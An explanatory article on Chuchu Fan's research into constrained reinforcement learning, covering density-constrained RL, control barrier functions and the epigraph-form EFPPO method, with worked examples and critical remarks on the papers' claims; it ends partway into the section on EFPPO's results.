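# Chuchu Fan's work on constrained and stabilize-avoid reinforcement learning

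## Average constraints, hard constraints and safety certificates

Chuchu Fan is an associate professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where she directs the Reliable Autonomous Systems Lab (REALM). She earned her doctorate at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, then worked as a postdoctoral researcher at Caltech. She won the 2020 Doctoral Dissertation Award of the Association for Computing Machinery. According to MIT Professional Education's *Chuchu Fan*, the group uses formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets its specification), machine learning and control theory to design, analyse and verify safe autonomous systems. Its work now extends beyond robots and aircraft, and the seven papers in MIT REALM's *ICLR 2026 Paper Announcements* range from safe controllers to language models that write and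 run code.

Two of the lab's papers study reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error, with restrictions on what the system may do. *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Chen and Fan, 2021) limits how often a system visits each state. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (So and Fan, 2023) trains controllers to settle in a goal region without ever entering a forbidden one, and tests the method on a simulated F-16 fighter. Both papers depart from the usual approach to safety in reinforcement learning, which is to define a penalty for bad behaviour and cap its average.

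### States, policies and values

Suppose an aircraft must hold a low altitude without hitting the ground. Its *state* is the list of numbers that describe it at one moment, such as altitude, speed and pitch. The F-16 model used by So and Fan has 17 of these numbers. An *action* is a setting of the controls, and a *policy* is the rule, here usually a neural network, that chooses an action in each state. After every step the aircraft receives a *reward*, say 1 if it is within ten metres of the target altitude and 0 otherwise.

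Rewards that come later usually count for less. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward at step *t* by γ^*t*, so with γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an immediate one. The *value function* adds up what a policy can expect to collect from a given state onwards:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big].$$

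Here π is the policy, and the expectation averages over the randomness in the policy and the environment. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest value.

Nothing so far penalizes hitting the ground. A designer could subtract a penalty for each crash, but would have to guess its size. If the penalty is too small, the best policy will sometimes crash to get more time at the target altitude. If it is very large, training may produce a policy that climbs away from the ground and stays high.

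### A limit on the average

The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) takes the guess away by keeping reward and cost apart. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace it to Eitan Altman's work of 1999 and describe it as the prevalent formalism in the field. With a single cost *c* and a threshold *d*, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d.$$

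Suppose that *c* is 1 at the step when the aircraft hits the ground, which ends the flight, and 0 at every other step, and that *d* is 0.01. Without discounting, a policy that crashes in one flight out of a hundred meets the constraint exactly. Discounting makes the constraint a worse measure of safety because it allows more crashes if they happen later. With γ = 0.99, a policy that crashes in seven flights out of a hundred, each time at step 200, has an expected cost of 0.07 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.0094, and meets the constraint. If the same seven crashes happened at step 10, the expected cost would be about 0.063 and the policy would violate the constraint.

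If risky flying earns more reward, the optimal policy will take as much risk as *d* permits, so using up the allowance is not a sign of bad training. Altman proved that the optimal policy may have to choose actions at random. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that this is because a mixture of actions can meet the thresholds exactly when a fixed choice would overshoot them.

Researchers accept this because the cost has the same form as the reward. They can multiply the cost by a weight λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, and subtract it from the reward. This gives an ordinary problem with reward *r* − λ*c*, which standard algorithms can handle. The algorithm raises λ while the policy violates the constraint and lowers it when the cost is below the limit, so the penalty does not need to be set by hand. This approach is sensible for fuel or wear on a part, where the operator cares about the total.

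Setting *d* to zero requires the average cost to be zero, which rules out crashes because the cost is never negative. But So and Fan point out that the resulting problem can be ill-conditioned, because λ rises as long as any violation remains and never decreases.

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a brief overview of the field that lists multipliers alongside interior-point methods, projection of the policy back into the permitted set, penalty methods, and the epigraph form that So and Fan introduced to this setting in 2023. It also distinguishes CMDPs from work that requires safety with probability one or in each individual state.

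### A limit at every step

A *hard constraint* allows no violation at any time. To write one down, the designer picks a function *h* of the state that is positive exactly in the unsafe states, and requires

$$h(x_k)\le 0\quad\text{for every step } k\ge 0.$$

Control engineers write *x* for the state and *u* for the action, where reinforcement learning researchers write *s* and *a*. For the aircraft, *h* can be minus the altitude. One function can also combine several limits. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a drone that must stay between a minimum and a maximum altitude, where *h* is the larger of the shortfall below the minimum and the excess above the maximum.

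The hard constraint holds exactly when the largest value of *h* along the whole flight is at most zero. A single step underground violates it, regardless of how many other steps are at a safe height. The value function must therefore predict the largest future value of *h* instead of a discounted sum of costs. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms work with sums, which is why So and Fan had to derive new update rules before they could use one.

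Their formulation also assumes that the current state and action fully determine the next state. If wind gusts can be arbitrarily strong, no policy can guarantee that the constraints hold at every step, and at best they hold with some probability.

### States from which a crash is already certain

A state can satisfy *h*(*x*) ≤ 0 even when no policy can prevent a later violation. So and colleagues use the example of a car that follows another, where the weather determines how hard it can brake. Suppose the car ahead holds its speed while the follower, 30 metres behind, closes on it at 20 metres per second. On a wet road that allows braking at 5 metres per second squared, the follower needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop closing. The state is not yet unsafe, because the cars have not touched, but no policy can prevent the collision. On a dry road that allows braking at 8 metres per second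 squared, the follower needs only 25 metres, so it can avoid a collision from the same positions and speeds.

The same calculation applies to the aircraft. If it sinks at speed *v* and can accelerate upwards at no more than *a*, it needs a height of at least *v*²/(2*a*) to pull out. At 100 metres, with *a* = 10 metres per second squared, a crash is unavoidable if the sink rate is above about 45 metres per second.

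A *control-invariant set* is a set of states within which some controller can keep the system forever. The largest such set with no unsafe states contains every state from which a policy can stay safe. Because real actuators have limits, it is usually smaller than the set of states with *h*(*x*) ≤ 0. Requiring safety from every starting state, including those outside this set, makes the problem unsolvable. If policies are scored by their worst case over all those starting states, they all fail equally, as So and colleagues note, and the score can't distinguish a good policy from a useless one.

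Finding the boundary is difficult. The classical method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, computes the set by solving a partial differential equation on a grid over the state space. According to So and Fan, this is practical only up to about five state variables. A grid with only ten points along each of the F-16's 17 variables would have 10¹⁷ points.

### Functions that certify a controller

Control theory offers a way to prove safety without mapping every trajectory. A *certificate* is a function of the state that proves a controller is safe or stable if certain properties hold everywhere they are required to. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) surveyed attempts to represent certificates with neural networks. The definitions below follow that survey, with slightly simplified notation. A dot over a function, as in $\dot V(x,u)$, means its rate of change when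 the system is in state *x* and takes action *u*. "Inf" is the lowest value any permitted action can reach, and *a* is now a positive constant that sets a rate.

A *control Lyapunov function* certifies stability. It is zero at the goal, here level flight at the target altitude, and positive everywhere else, and in every state some permitted action makes it shrink at a rate proportional to its size:

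$$\inf_u \dot V(x,u)\le -a\,V(x).$$

*V* is usually compared to energy, because a system that keeps losing energy comes to rest. A valid *V* proves that a controller can bring the aircraft to its target and hold it there, provided the controller always picks actions that decrease *V* and varies them smoothly enough. It does not guarantee that the aircraft stays above the ground, since *V* can keep decreasing along a path that dips below the surface.

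Safety is the business of the *control barrier function*. It is positive in every unsafe state, and some permitted action always satisfies

$$\inf_u \dot B(x,u)\le -a\,B(x).$$

The formula looks the same as the one for *V*, but *B* is negative in the states it certifies. There the right-hand side is positive, so *B* may rise, though more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it may not rise at all. An aircraft that starts with *B*(*x*) ≤ 0 and keeps to such actions therefore never leaves that region, and the region is a control-invariant set free of unsafe states. Whether the aircraft ever gets to its target is another matter. (Many authors reverse the sign. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, for instance, make the function positive where the system is safe.)

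The constraint function *h* generally cannot be used as *B*, for the same reason the car fails to stop. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) works through the simplest case, an object at position *p* ≥ 0 with velocity *v* and an acceleration of at most 1 in either direction. A standard recipe gives the candidate *B* = −*v* − α*p*, which permits an approach speed of up to α*p*, in proportion to the distance. The highest speed from which the object can still stop is √(2*p*), which grows more slowly. Beyond *p* = 2/α², the candidate therefore allows states from which a collision is certain. Only α = 0 is valid, which would mean an aircraft could never descend.

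A better construction, from Ames and colleagues, starts from a fixed escape manoeuvre, such as a full pull-up. For each state, they suppose that the aircraft begins the manoeuvre and record the closest it would come to violating its limits. Under mild conditions, this number is a valid barrier function of the state. The set of states it certifies as safe depends on how good the manoeuvre is.

Engineers can impose the Lyapunov and barrier conditions together to get both stability and safety. At each moment, the controller solves a small optimization problem to find the gentlest action that satisfies the barrier condition, relaxing the Lyapunov condition when the two conflict. The aircraft then stays safe but can get stuck when no safe direction leads closer to the goal, which Dawson and colleagues call deadlock.

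A *control Lyapunov barrier function* avoids the conflict by doing both jobs with one function. Dawson, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, require that *W* be zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, that it be at most some level *c* throughout a designated safe set and above *c* in every unsafe state, and that

$$\inf_u \dot W(x,u)\le -a\,W(x).$$

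Since *W* can only decrease, an aircraft that starts with *W* at or below *c* never enters the unsafe states, where *W* is above *c*, and it converges to the goal. A valid *W* thus proves both safety and stability. The designated safe set must lie inside the control-invariant set, because no valid *W* exists if the designer includes a state from which the aircraft cannot stay safe. Nobody knows the control-invariant set of a complicated aircraft in advance, and So and Fan give this as the reason such functions are hard to train.

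All of these proofs require a valid certificate. A neural network learns a certificate from sampled states. The training program measures how badly the network violates the certificate's conditions at each sample and adjusts the weights to reduce the violation. Dawson and colleagues stress that even zero total violation is only statistical evidence of validity, because the conditions must also hold between the samples. Their introductory example, a pendulum with two state variables, used 10,000 samples, as many as a 100 by 100 grid. A grid with the same number of points over 17 variables would have fewer than two points along each axis.

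In the 2021 experiments, Dawson and colleagues found small violations in a sparse part of the state space, and conceded that "good empirical performance is not a substitute for guarantees". So and colleagues likewise say they can claim no safety guarantee for their learned barrier functions until someone verifies the condition on $\dot B$. Even then, the proof covers only the equations of motion used in the verification. If the real aircraft is heavier or has more drag, the proof no longer applies unless the certificate was built to cover that difference, as the 2021 version is for a bounded range of such parameters.

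## Limiting how often a system visits each state

Hard constraints and certificates deal with states that a system must never enter. Many practical limits are looser, such as how many cars a charging station can take or how long a motor can run hot. Density-constrained reinforcement learning (DCRL), developed by Qin and colleagues, lets the designer set a minimum and maximum number of visits for each state.

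### Density as a count of visits

The *state density* of *s* under a policy π is the discounted expected number of visits to *s*:

$$\rho^\pi(s)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s\mid \pi,\ s_0\sim\phi),$$

where φ is the distribution of starting states. The system is always in some state, so the densities of all states add up to 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 there are ten discounted visits to share out, and fewer visits to one state mean more visits to others. The DCRL problem is

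$$\max_\pi \int \phi(s)V^\pi(s)\,ds\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho_{\min}(s)\le\rho^\pi(s)\le\rho_{\max}(s)\ \text{ for every } s.$$

The two limits are functions of the state, so each state can have its own pair. A field that needs pesticide gets both a minimum and a maximum, and an unsafe state gets a maximum of zero.

A policy's expected total cost is the sum, over all states, of each state's cost multiplied by the expected number of visits to it. The constraint of a CMDP is therefore a limit on a weighted integral of the density, ∫ρ(*s*)*c*(*s*) d*s* ≤ *d*, which Qin and colleagues call a special case of a density constraint. It doesn't limit each state separately, since a policy can visit one costly state more often if it visits another less. A CMDP can limit visits to a single state with a cost that is 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else. But limiting visits to every state requires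 a separate cost, value function and threshold for each one, and a continuous state space has infinitely many states. Qin and colleagues conclude that methods based on value functions cannot handle the general problem. Their argument is convincing when the limits vary across a large state space, but for a farm with five fields, a CMDP with a few costs per field would be enough.

### How the limits become rewards

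The expected reward is a weighted integral of the density too. If the reward depends only on the state, it equals ∫ρ(*s*)*r*(*s*) d*s*. Now give every state two Lagrange multipliers, σ₋(*s*) for its minimum and σ₊(*s*) for its maximum, neither of them negative. Adding the weighted constraints to the reward and collecting the terms that contain ρ gives

$$\int \rho\,r+\int\sigma_-(\rho-\rho_{\min})+\int\sigma_+(\rho_{\max}-\rho)=\int\rho\,(r+\sigma_--\sigma_+)+\int(\sigma_+\rho_{\max}-\sigma_-\rho_{\min}).$$

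The last integral does not depend on the policy, so for fixed multipliers, the best policy is the one that earns the most modified reward, *r* + σ₋ − σ₊. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can search for it. The multipliers lower the reward in states visited too often and raise it in states visited too rarely.

Qin and colleagues prove that a policy solves the original problem if it is optimal for the modified reward, satisfies all the limits, and has a positive multiplier only where it meets a limit exactly. Any other policy that satisfies the limits incurs no larger a penalty, because the first policy is already at the maximum wherever σ₊ is positive. It also receives at least as large a bonus, because the first policy is at the minimum wherever σ₋ is positive. Since its modified reward is still no higher, its original reward cannot be higher either.

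The algorithm searches for such a policy in a loop. It begins with all multipliers at zero and trains a policy on the modified reward. It then runs the policy, estimates its density, and updates the multipliers with a step size α:

$$\sigma_+\leftarrow\max(0,\ \sigma_++\alpha(\rho^\pi-\rho_{\max})),\qquad \sigma_-\leftarrow\max(0,\ \sigma_-+\alpha(\rho_{\min}-\rho^\pi)).$$

It repeats these steps until the theorem's conditions hold.

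With a finite number of states, a state's estimated density is the sum of γ^*j*/*N* over all visits to it, where *j* is the step of the visit and *N* is the number of runs. In a continuous space, two runs almost never pass through the same state, so DCRL uses *kernel density estimation*, which spreads each visit over nearby states. It also updates the multipliers at a sample of states and interpolates between them.

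Chen and Ames (2019), in *Duality between density function and value function*, chose a kernel that is zero beyond a fixed distance. They observed that a Gaussian kernel never falls to zero, so the estimated density in a danger zone stays positive even if no run goes there. A density limit of zero would then always seem violated, and its multiplier would never stop rising.

Kernel estimates also need many more samples as the number of variables grows. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study a broader class of problems, in which the objective is a concave function of the density, and describe estimating the density as a central difficulty. They prove that learning is efficient if a small set of known features determines how the system moves. They handle density constraints by penalizing violations,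 so the best policy may still exceed a limit if the extra reward outweighs the penalty. The DCRL experiments largely avoid the difficulty of estimating density by limiting it along few dimensions. In one experiment, the motor has six state variables, but the limit concerns only its temperature.

### An illustration with two stations

Even with perfect estimates, the loop may never settle, as a made-up example shows. An electric vehicle starts at station B and at each step chooses whether to be at A or B next. It earns 1 for every step at A and nothing at B, and γ = 0.9. If it always chooses A, the density of A is 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. If it chooses A with probability *p*, the density is 9*p*. If the density of A is limited to 3, the vehicle can earn at most 3, by choosing A with probability 1/3.

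Suppose the loop runs with α = 0.1. The modified reward at A is 1 − σ, where σ is the multiplier on A's maximum. When σ is below 1, the best policy always chooses A, and σ rises by 0.1 × (9 − 3) = 0.6 each iteration. When σ is above 1, the best policy always chooses B, and σ falls by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 each iteration.

| Round | σ | Best policy | Density of A | Next σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | always A | 9 | 0.6 |
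| 2 | 0.6 | always A | 9 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | always B | 0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | always A | 9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | always B | 0 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1.2 | always B | 0 | 0.9 |

From round 3 onwards, σ cycles through 1.2, 0.9 and 1.5. The density averages 3 over each cycle, but no policy in the cycle has a density of 3. A smaller step makes σ swing less, but the density still jumps between 9 and 0. At exactly σ = 1, all policies earn the same modified reward, so the algorithm has no basis for picking the right one. The duality theorem still holds, because choosing A one time in three with σ = 1 meets all its conditions, but it only gives us a way to check a solution once we have one.

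Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same behaviour in a problem where an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions. The multiplier kept crossing 1, the policy switched between always staying in a region and always leaving it, and only the average over time met the requirement. To fix this, they keep updating the multipliers after training and feed them to the policy as an input. The agent then keeps switching and, over a long enough run, meets the requirement with probability one.

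Such swings also occur in larger problems. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated walker to stay below a height limit. Within a single run, the walker alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground, although the average over several runs looked smooth. Qin and colleagues plot averages over ten trials, which could hide these swings.

Their convergence theorem excludes the problem by assumption. The objective, written as a quantity to minimize, is *f*(ρ) = −∫ρ*r*. Qin and colleagues assume that *f* is *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upwards at least as sharply as the parabola μρ²/2 for some positive μ. If each round of training misses the best policy by at most ε, the multipliers end up within a constant times √(ε/μ) of optimal ones. But *f* is linear in ρ, so μ is zero and the bound is infinite. They acknowledge that *f* may not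 satisfy the assumption and suggest adding a strongly convex term, known as a regularizer.

In the example, subtracting 0.05ρ² from the reward, where ρ is the density of A, gives μ = 0.1. The best density for a given σ becomes 10(1 − σ), capped at 9, so it changes gradually instead of jumping. Over the loop, the density goes from 9 to 4 to 3, and the loop stops at σ = 0.7. A stronger regularizer can keep the vehicle from using its full allowance. Subtracting 0.25ρ² would lower the best density to 2, leaving a third of the allowance unused. The regularizer also makes the reward at A depend on how often the policy goes there, so a standard algorithm can no longer solve the inner problem as it stands.

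Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, use a more convenient regularizer, a bonus for randomness (*entropy*) in the choice of actions, which existing algorithms can handle. With this bonus, each set of multipliers has a single best policy, and they prove that the final policy approaches the optimum. With a bonus weight of 0.1, the multiplier in the two-station example settles near 1.08, where the policy chooses A one time in three. The usual alternative is to store every policy from training and draw one at random. Lu and colleagues object that the constraint then holds only on average over the draw, and any one policy may break it badly. This might be acceptable for a fleet, where a third of the vehicles would stay parked at A permanently, but not for a single vehicle.

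### Vehicles, motors and crops

Qin and colleagues tested DCRL in simulation against three methods that constrain expected cost. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) improves the policy in small steps that respect the constraint. Projection-based CPO (PCPO) takes an unconstrained step and then moves the policy back into the permitted set. RCPO, from *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), is the most similar to DCRL. It puts a Lagrange multiplier on the expected cost and adjusts the multiplier more slowly than the policy.

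The largest test used electric vehicles on a map of Manhattan with 1,024 intersections and 137 charging stations. Each vehicle chose a direction at every intersection and a charging time at every station. It lost reward in proportion to the distance it drove and gained a reward of 10 for reaching its destination. One constraint limited how often vehicles ran low on energy, and another limited the density of vehicles at each station. These constraints conflict because longer charging makes the stations fuller. Over ten trials, all four methods kept enough energy in the vehicles, but only DCRL kept the stations within their density limits, and it also earned the highest reward.

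How strongly this result supports the method depends on the constraints given to the baselines. Qin and colleagues converted the density limits into cost thresholds for the baselines, but do not say whether each station had its own cost. If RCPO had 137 separate costs and multipliers, it would have been solving nearly the same problem as DCRL. They also simulated 2,000 trips by one vehicle at a time and counted them as a fleet of 2,000, so the vehicles never interacted.

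In the motor test, the controller had to follow a changing target speed without keeping the motor at high temperatures for too long. DCRL reduced power when the motor became too hot, even though the target speed was still high, and raised it again once the motor cooled. RCPO stopped increasing power but did not reduce it, so the motor stayed hot for longer than the limit allowed.

The crop-spraying drone released pesticide at a constant rate, so the dose a field received depended on how long the drone spent above it. In the main test, DCRL gave the correct dose to the largest share of the land and finished in the fewest steps. In two other tests with different requirements for the fields, RCPO controlled the dose about as well as DCRL but took longer.

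Qin and colleagues also tested DCRL on five standard benchmarks whose constraints are ordinary expected costs. Three came from the CPO paper. The other two, in which a simulated car must avoid hazards, came from the Safety-Gym suite. DCRL generally earned more reward within the thresholds than the other three methods. On the hardest CPO task, which uses a four-legged robot, it trailed PCPO for the first 400 rounds of training, and all four methods ended only near the threshold. In a simulated Mars rover task with a single danger zone, DCRL and RCPO performed about equally well.

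The delivery-network test isolates the effect of the multiplier update. Vans had to visit each of 10, 20 or 100 service points with at least a given density while keeping the driving distance as short as possible. Qin and colleagues compared DCRL with a version that replaces the update with a cross-entropy search, which samples many sets of multipliers, trains a policy for each, and samples again around the best. With 10 points and the lowest minimum density, DCRL took 1.35 seconds and the search took 163.69 seconds. With 100 points and the highest minimum density, DCRL took 153.86 seconds, while the search found no solution within the 600-second limit.

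The search timed out in three of the nine cases, and DCRL found a shorter route in five of the other six. With 10 points, however, DCRL's cost was 2.91 for a minimum density of 0.1 and 2.66 for a minimum of 0.3. Any policy that meets the 0.3 minimum also meets the 0.1 minimum, so if the network was the same in both cases, DCRL's solution for 0.1 was not optimal.

### Where the limits fail to hold

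Qin and colleagues describe the constraints as "guaranteed to be satisfied" in the abstract, but in the conclusion they write that the algorithm "does not guarantee the satisfaction of density constraints during training" and report occasional violations in early rounds. These violations are expected because the multipliers start at zero, so the first policy ignores the limits. They are harmless in a simulator but could cause a real motor to overheat.

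The abstract's claim is too strong even if it is read as applying only to the finished policy. The duality theorem covers a policy that meets its conditions exactly. The convergence theorem allows for imperfect training, but it bounds the error in the multipliers and in the value of the dual problem, and does not guarantee that the final policy respects every limit. The algorithm also checks the limits against an estimated density, which may be lower than the true density.

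A policy that respects the limits can still visit states the designer would rather avoid, because any positive maximum permits some visits. The density is also an average over runs and a sum over time, so an empty station at night can offset a queue at noon. *Scalable Ride-Sourcing Vehicle Rebalancing with Service Accessibility Guarantee* (2025) avoids the second problem in ride-hailing by restricting how the fleet is distributed at every step.

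Even when a limit holds on average at every step, a real fleet can exceed it. In *Policy Synthesis for Finite Populations of MDP Agents*, Fu and Dubey (2026) simulated fleets of electric vehicles in which no more than half the vehicles were supposed to fast-charge at once. A standard planner held the expected share at exactly one half, and the actual share exceeded the limit about half the time. Larger fleets did not help, and with 200 vehicles the violation rate at the worst time step was 51 per cent. Fu and Dubey's method kept the average near 42 per cent, which lowered that rate to 7 per cent in the 200-vehicle fleet and reduced the reward by about 4 per cent. They did not test DCRL, but a policy that reaches its density limit has the same weakness.

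Some requirements cannot be expressed as a minimum and a maximum. In *Situational-Constrained Sequential Resources Allocation via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) build on DCRL to handle if-then rules, such as "if this region receives more than a certain amount, that one must receive at least a minimum". For comparison, they gave DCRL one half of each rule at a time, requiring it either to keep the condition false or to make the consequence true. DCRL sometimes succeeded, but with a much lower reward. In a crop-spraying task where the drone had to treat regions equally if it could not supply them all adequately, both methods eliminated violations, with average rewards of −31.3 for DCRL and −9.5 for the new method. The reward falls with every unit of pesticide, so DCRL used far more of it.

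## Settling in a goal region without entering a forbidden one

DCRL's density limits hold only on average. EFPPO, which So and Fan published in 2023, is for tasks in which the system must satisfy a hard constraint and settle in a goal region.

### Arriving and staying

In a *stabilize-avoid problem*, a policy succeeds from a starting state if the system's distance from the goal region tends to zero and the system never enters the forbidden region. The aim is a policy that succeeds from as many starting states as possible. In a *reach-avoid problem*, the system only has to reach the goal region once, without entering the forbidden region on the way. Li, Gong and Herbert (2025), in *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability*, point out that this guarantees nothing after arrival, when the system may leave the goal region or even enter the forbidden one.

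So and Fan show the difference with a *double integrator*, an object on a line whose controller sets its acceleration, here between −1 and 1. The goal is position 1, at any velocity. The object starts at rest at position 0. Under full acceleration, it reaches the goal in about 1.4 seconds at a speed of about 1.4 and overshoots. A controller that minimizes the time to the goal then turns the object around and sends it through again, so it keeps oscillating. A stabilizing controller can accelerate for the first half of the distance and brake for the second, which takes 2 seconds but stops the object at the goal.

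The two problems have similar solutions if the goal contains only *equilibrium points*, states where some action keeps the system in place. The F-16's goal in So and Fan's test is a band of altitudes, which includes level flight at 100 feet but also a steep dive through 100 feet. A designer could shrink the goal to its equilibrium points, but they are hard to find in a complicated system. Li and colleagues solve the stabilize-avoid problem without learning, and their method allows for the worst possible disturbance. They demonstrate it on a car model with three state variables.

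### Turning the constraint into a budget

So and Fan choose a cost *l*(*x*) that is zero in the goal region and positive outside it, and look for the policy that solves

$$\min_\pi\ \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} l(x_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x_k)\le 0\ \text{ for every } k\ge 0.$$

A system that repeatedly leaves the goal region by the same amount has an infinite total cost, so if the total is finite, *l* must tend to zero. For the unconstrained problem, a known theorem guarantees under mild assumptions that the optimal policy stabilizes the system. So and Fan say the proof could extend to the constrained problem under certain conditions, but they leave this to future work.

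To handle the constraint, they rewrite the problem in *epigraph form*. (The epigraph of a function is the set of points on or above its graph.) Take any problem that minimizes *J*(*x*) subject to *h*(*x*) ≤ 0. Minimizing *J* is the same as finding the smallest number *z* such that *J*(*x*) ≤ *z* for some permitted *x*. The two conditions *h*(*x*) ≤ 0 and *J*(*x*) − *z* ≤ 0 both hold exactly when the larger of the two left-hand sides is at most zero, so the problem becomes

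$$\min_z\ z\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_x\ \max\{h(x),\ J(x)-z\}\le 0.$$

The inner problem, over *x*, is now unconstrained, and the outer problem has only one unknown, the number *z*, which So and Fan call a cost budget.

As a made-up example, let *J*(*x*) = *x*² and *h*(*x*) = 1 − *x*. The constraint requires *x* to be at least 1, so the answer is *x* = 1, where *J* is 1. For a given budget *z*, the solution to the inner problem is the positive *x* at which 1 − *x* equals *x*² − *z*, because increasing *x* lowers the first term and raises the second.

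| Budget *z* | Best *x* | Inner value | Cost *x*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.618 | 0.382 | 0.382 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | −1 | 4 |

A budget of 0 is too small, so even the best compromise violates the constraint. A budget of 5 is larger than necessary, and the solution to the inner problem uses the excess for an unnecessary safety margin. The smallest budget with an inner value of at most zero is 1, which gives the right answer.

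In the control problem, a policy π takes the place of *x*. The total cost from the starting state, $C^\pi(x_0)$, takes the place of *J*, and the largest value of *h* along the trajectory, $H^\pi(x_0)$, takes the place of *h*:

$$V(x_0,z)=\min_\pi\ \max\{H^\pi(x_0),\ C^\pi(x_0)-z\}.$$

Reinforcement learning needs a rule that links the value of a state to the value of the next one, and the usual rule does not fit this mixture of a sum and a maximum. But the worst *h* from now on is the larger of the present *h* and the worst later *h*. Paying *l*(*x*) now also leaves *z* − *l*(*x*) for the rest of the journey. With *x*′ as the next state, this gives

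$$V(x,z)=\min_u\ \max\{h(x),\ V(x',\,z-l(x))\}.$$

If the budget is 5 and the current state has a cost of 2, the next state starts with a budget of 3. The policy takes both the state and the budget as inputs. It heads for the goal when the budget is small and mainly stays far from the forbidden region when the budget is large.

### Why a multiplier can only rise

A Lagrangian method would instead add λ times the total violation to the cost, where a step's violation is *h* if *h* is positive and zero otherwise. Violations are never negative, so λ never decreases.

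This does no harm in the scalar example, where λ = 2 is large enough to push *x* to 1. It becomes a problem when some violation always remains, as it does if training includes states from which a crash is already certain. In that case, So and Fan observe, λ grows until training becomes unstable or λ hits a cap. The gradient of the penalty, which the algorithm uses to update the policy, grows in proportion to λ. Dividing the whole objective by 1 + λ limits the penalty's gradient but shrinks the gradient of the cost. At λ = 99, the cost has a hundredth of its original influence, so training does little to steer the policy toward the goal.

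The budget *z* does not cause such growth, because it affects which term in the maximum is larger but not that term's gradient. It is also easier to choose a range for *z*, which is in units of cost, than for λ, which is an exchange rate between cost and violation. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026), which applies the epigraph form to connected vehicles, also notes that λ keeps rising unless the policy satisfies every constraint.

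In DCRL, a density limit of zero has the same effect. The density cannot fall below zero, so the update that Qin and colleagues use can never lower the multiplier, even with perfect density estimates.

### How EFPPO trains a controller

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy using its own trial runs. It estimates how much better each action turned out than the policy's average from that state, makes the better actions more likely, and limits how much their probabilities can change in one update. EFPPO (epigraph form PPO) works the same way but measures results with the new value function.

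Because PPO chooses actions at random to explore, and the average of a maximum differs from the maximum of the averages, So and Fan define the value one step at a time. They take the larger of the present *h* and the next state's value, then average over the possible actions. They also derive the matching gradient. If the present violation is worse than any predicted to follow, later actions drop out of the calculation because they cannot change the maximum.

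Training then has five steps:

1. Start each run in a random state with a random budget between 0 and an upper limit, *z*_max.
2. Update the policy and the value function with the modified PPO until they converge.
3. Remove the randomness by always taking the policy's most likely action, and fine-tune the value function to fit this fixed policy.
4. For a random sample of states, find the smallest budget at which *V*(*x*, *z*) ≤ 0. *Bisection* does this by repeatedly halving the interval that contains the answer.
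5. Train another network to predict this budget from the state.

During operation, the controller looks up the budget for its current state and then the action for that state and budget, without solving an optimization problem. A later paper, *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026), tries to simplify the search for *z* by dropping the root-finding step, which it describes as computationally demanding, and optimizing *z* during training.

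To set *z*_max, So and Fan run the training loop for a few iterations and multiply the largest total cost they see by a constant such as 1.5. Early policies are usually poor, so this tends to overestimate the cost of the best policy. They discount the costs and *h* with γ = 0.97 because the total cost is otherwise infinite from any state where the system cannot settle.

Discounting does not change the sign of *h*, so in principle a violation still registers however late it comes. But the F-16 simulation takes 20 steps per second, so a violation five seconds ahead counts for only 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, of an immediate one, and a small error in the learned value function could hide it. Discounting also weakens the argument for stability, because a system that stays outside the goal forever now has a finite cost.

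### Results on the hopper and the F-16

So and Fan tested EFPPO only in simulation. They compared it with ordinary PPO using a fixed penalty of 0, 1 or 10 for violations, and with CPPO, a Lagrangian method that adjusts λ with a feedback controller. They set CPPO's permitted violation to zero.

Several methods did well on two simple systems, including a double integrator with limits on position and speed. On the double integrator, EFPPO, CPPO and PPO with a penalty of 10 all stabilized every trajectory while staying safe, at average costs of 1.285, 1.314 and 1.299 respectively. MIT News' *A step toward safe and reliable autopilots for flying* incorrectly describes EFPPO as the only method that stabilized every trajectory safely.

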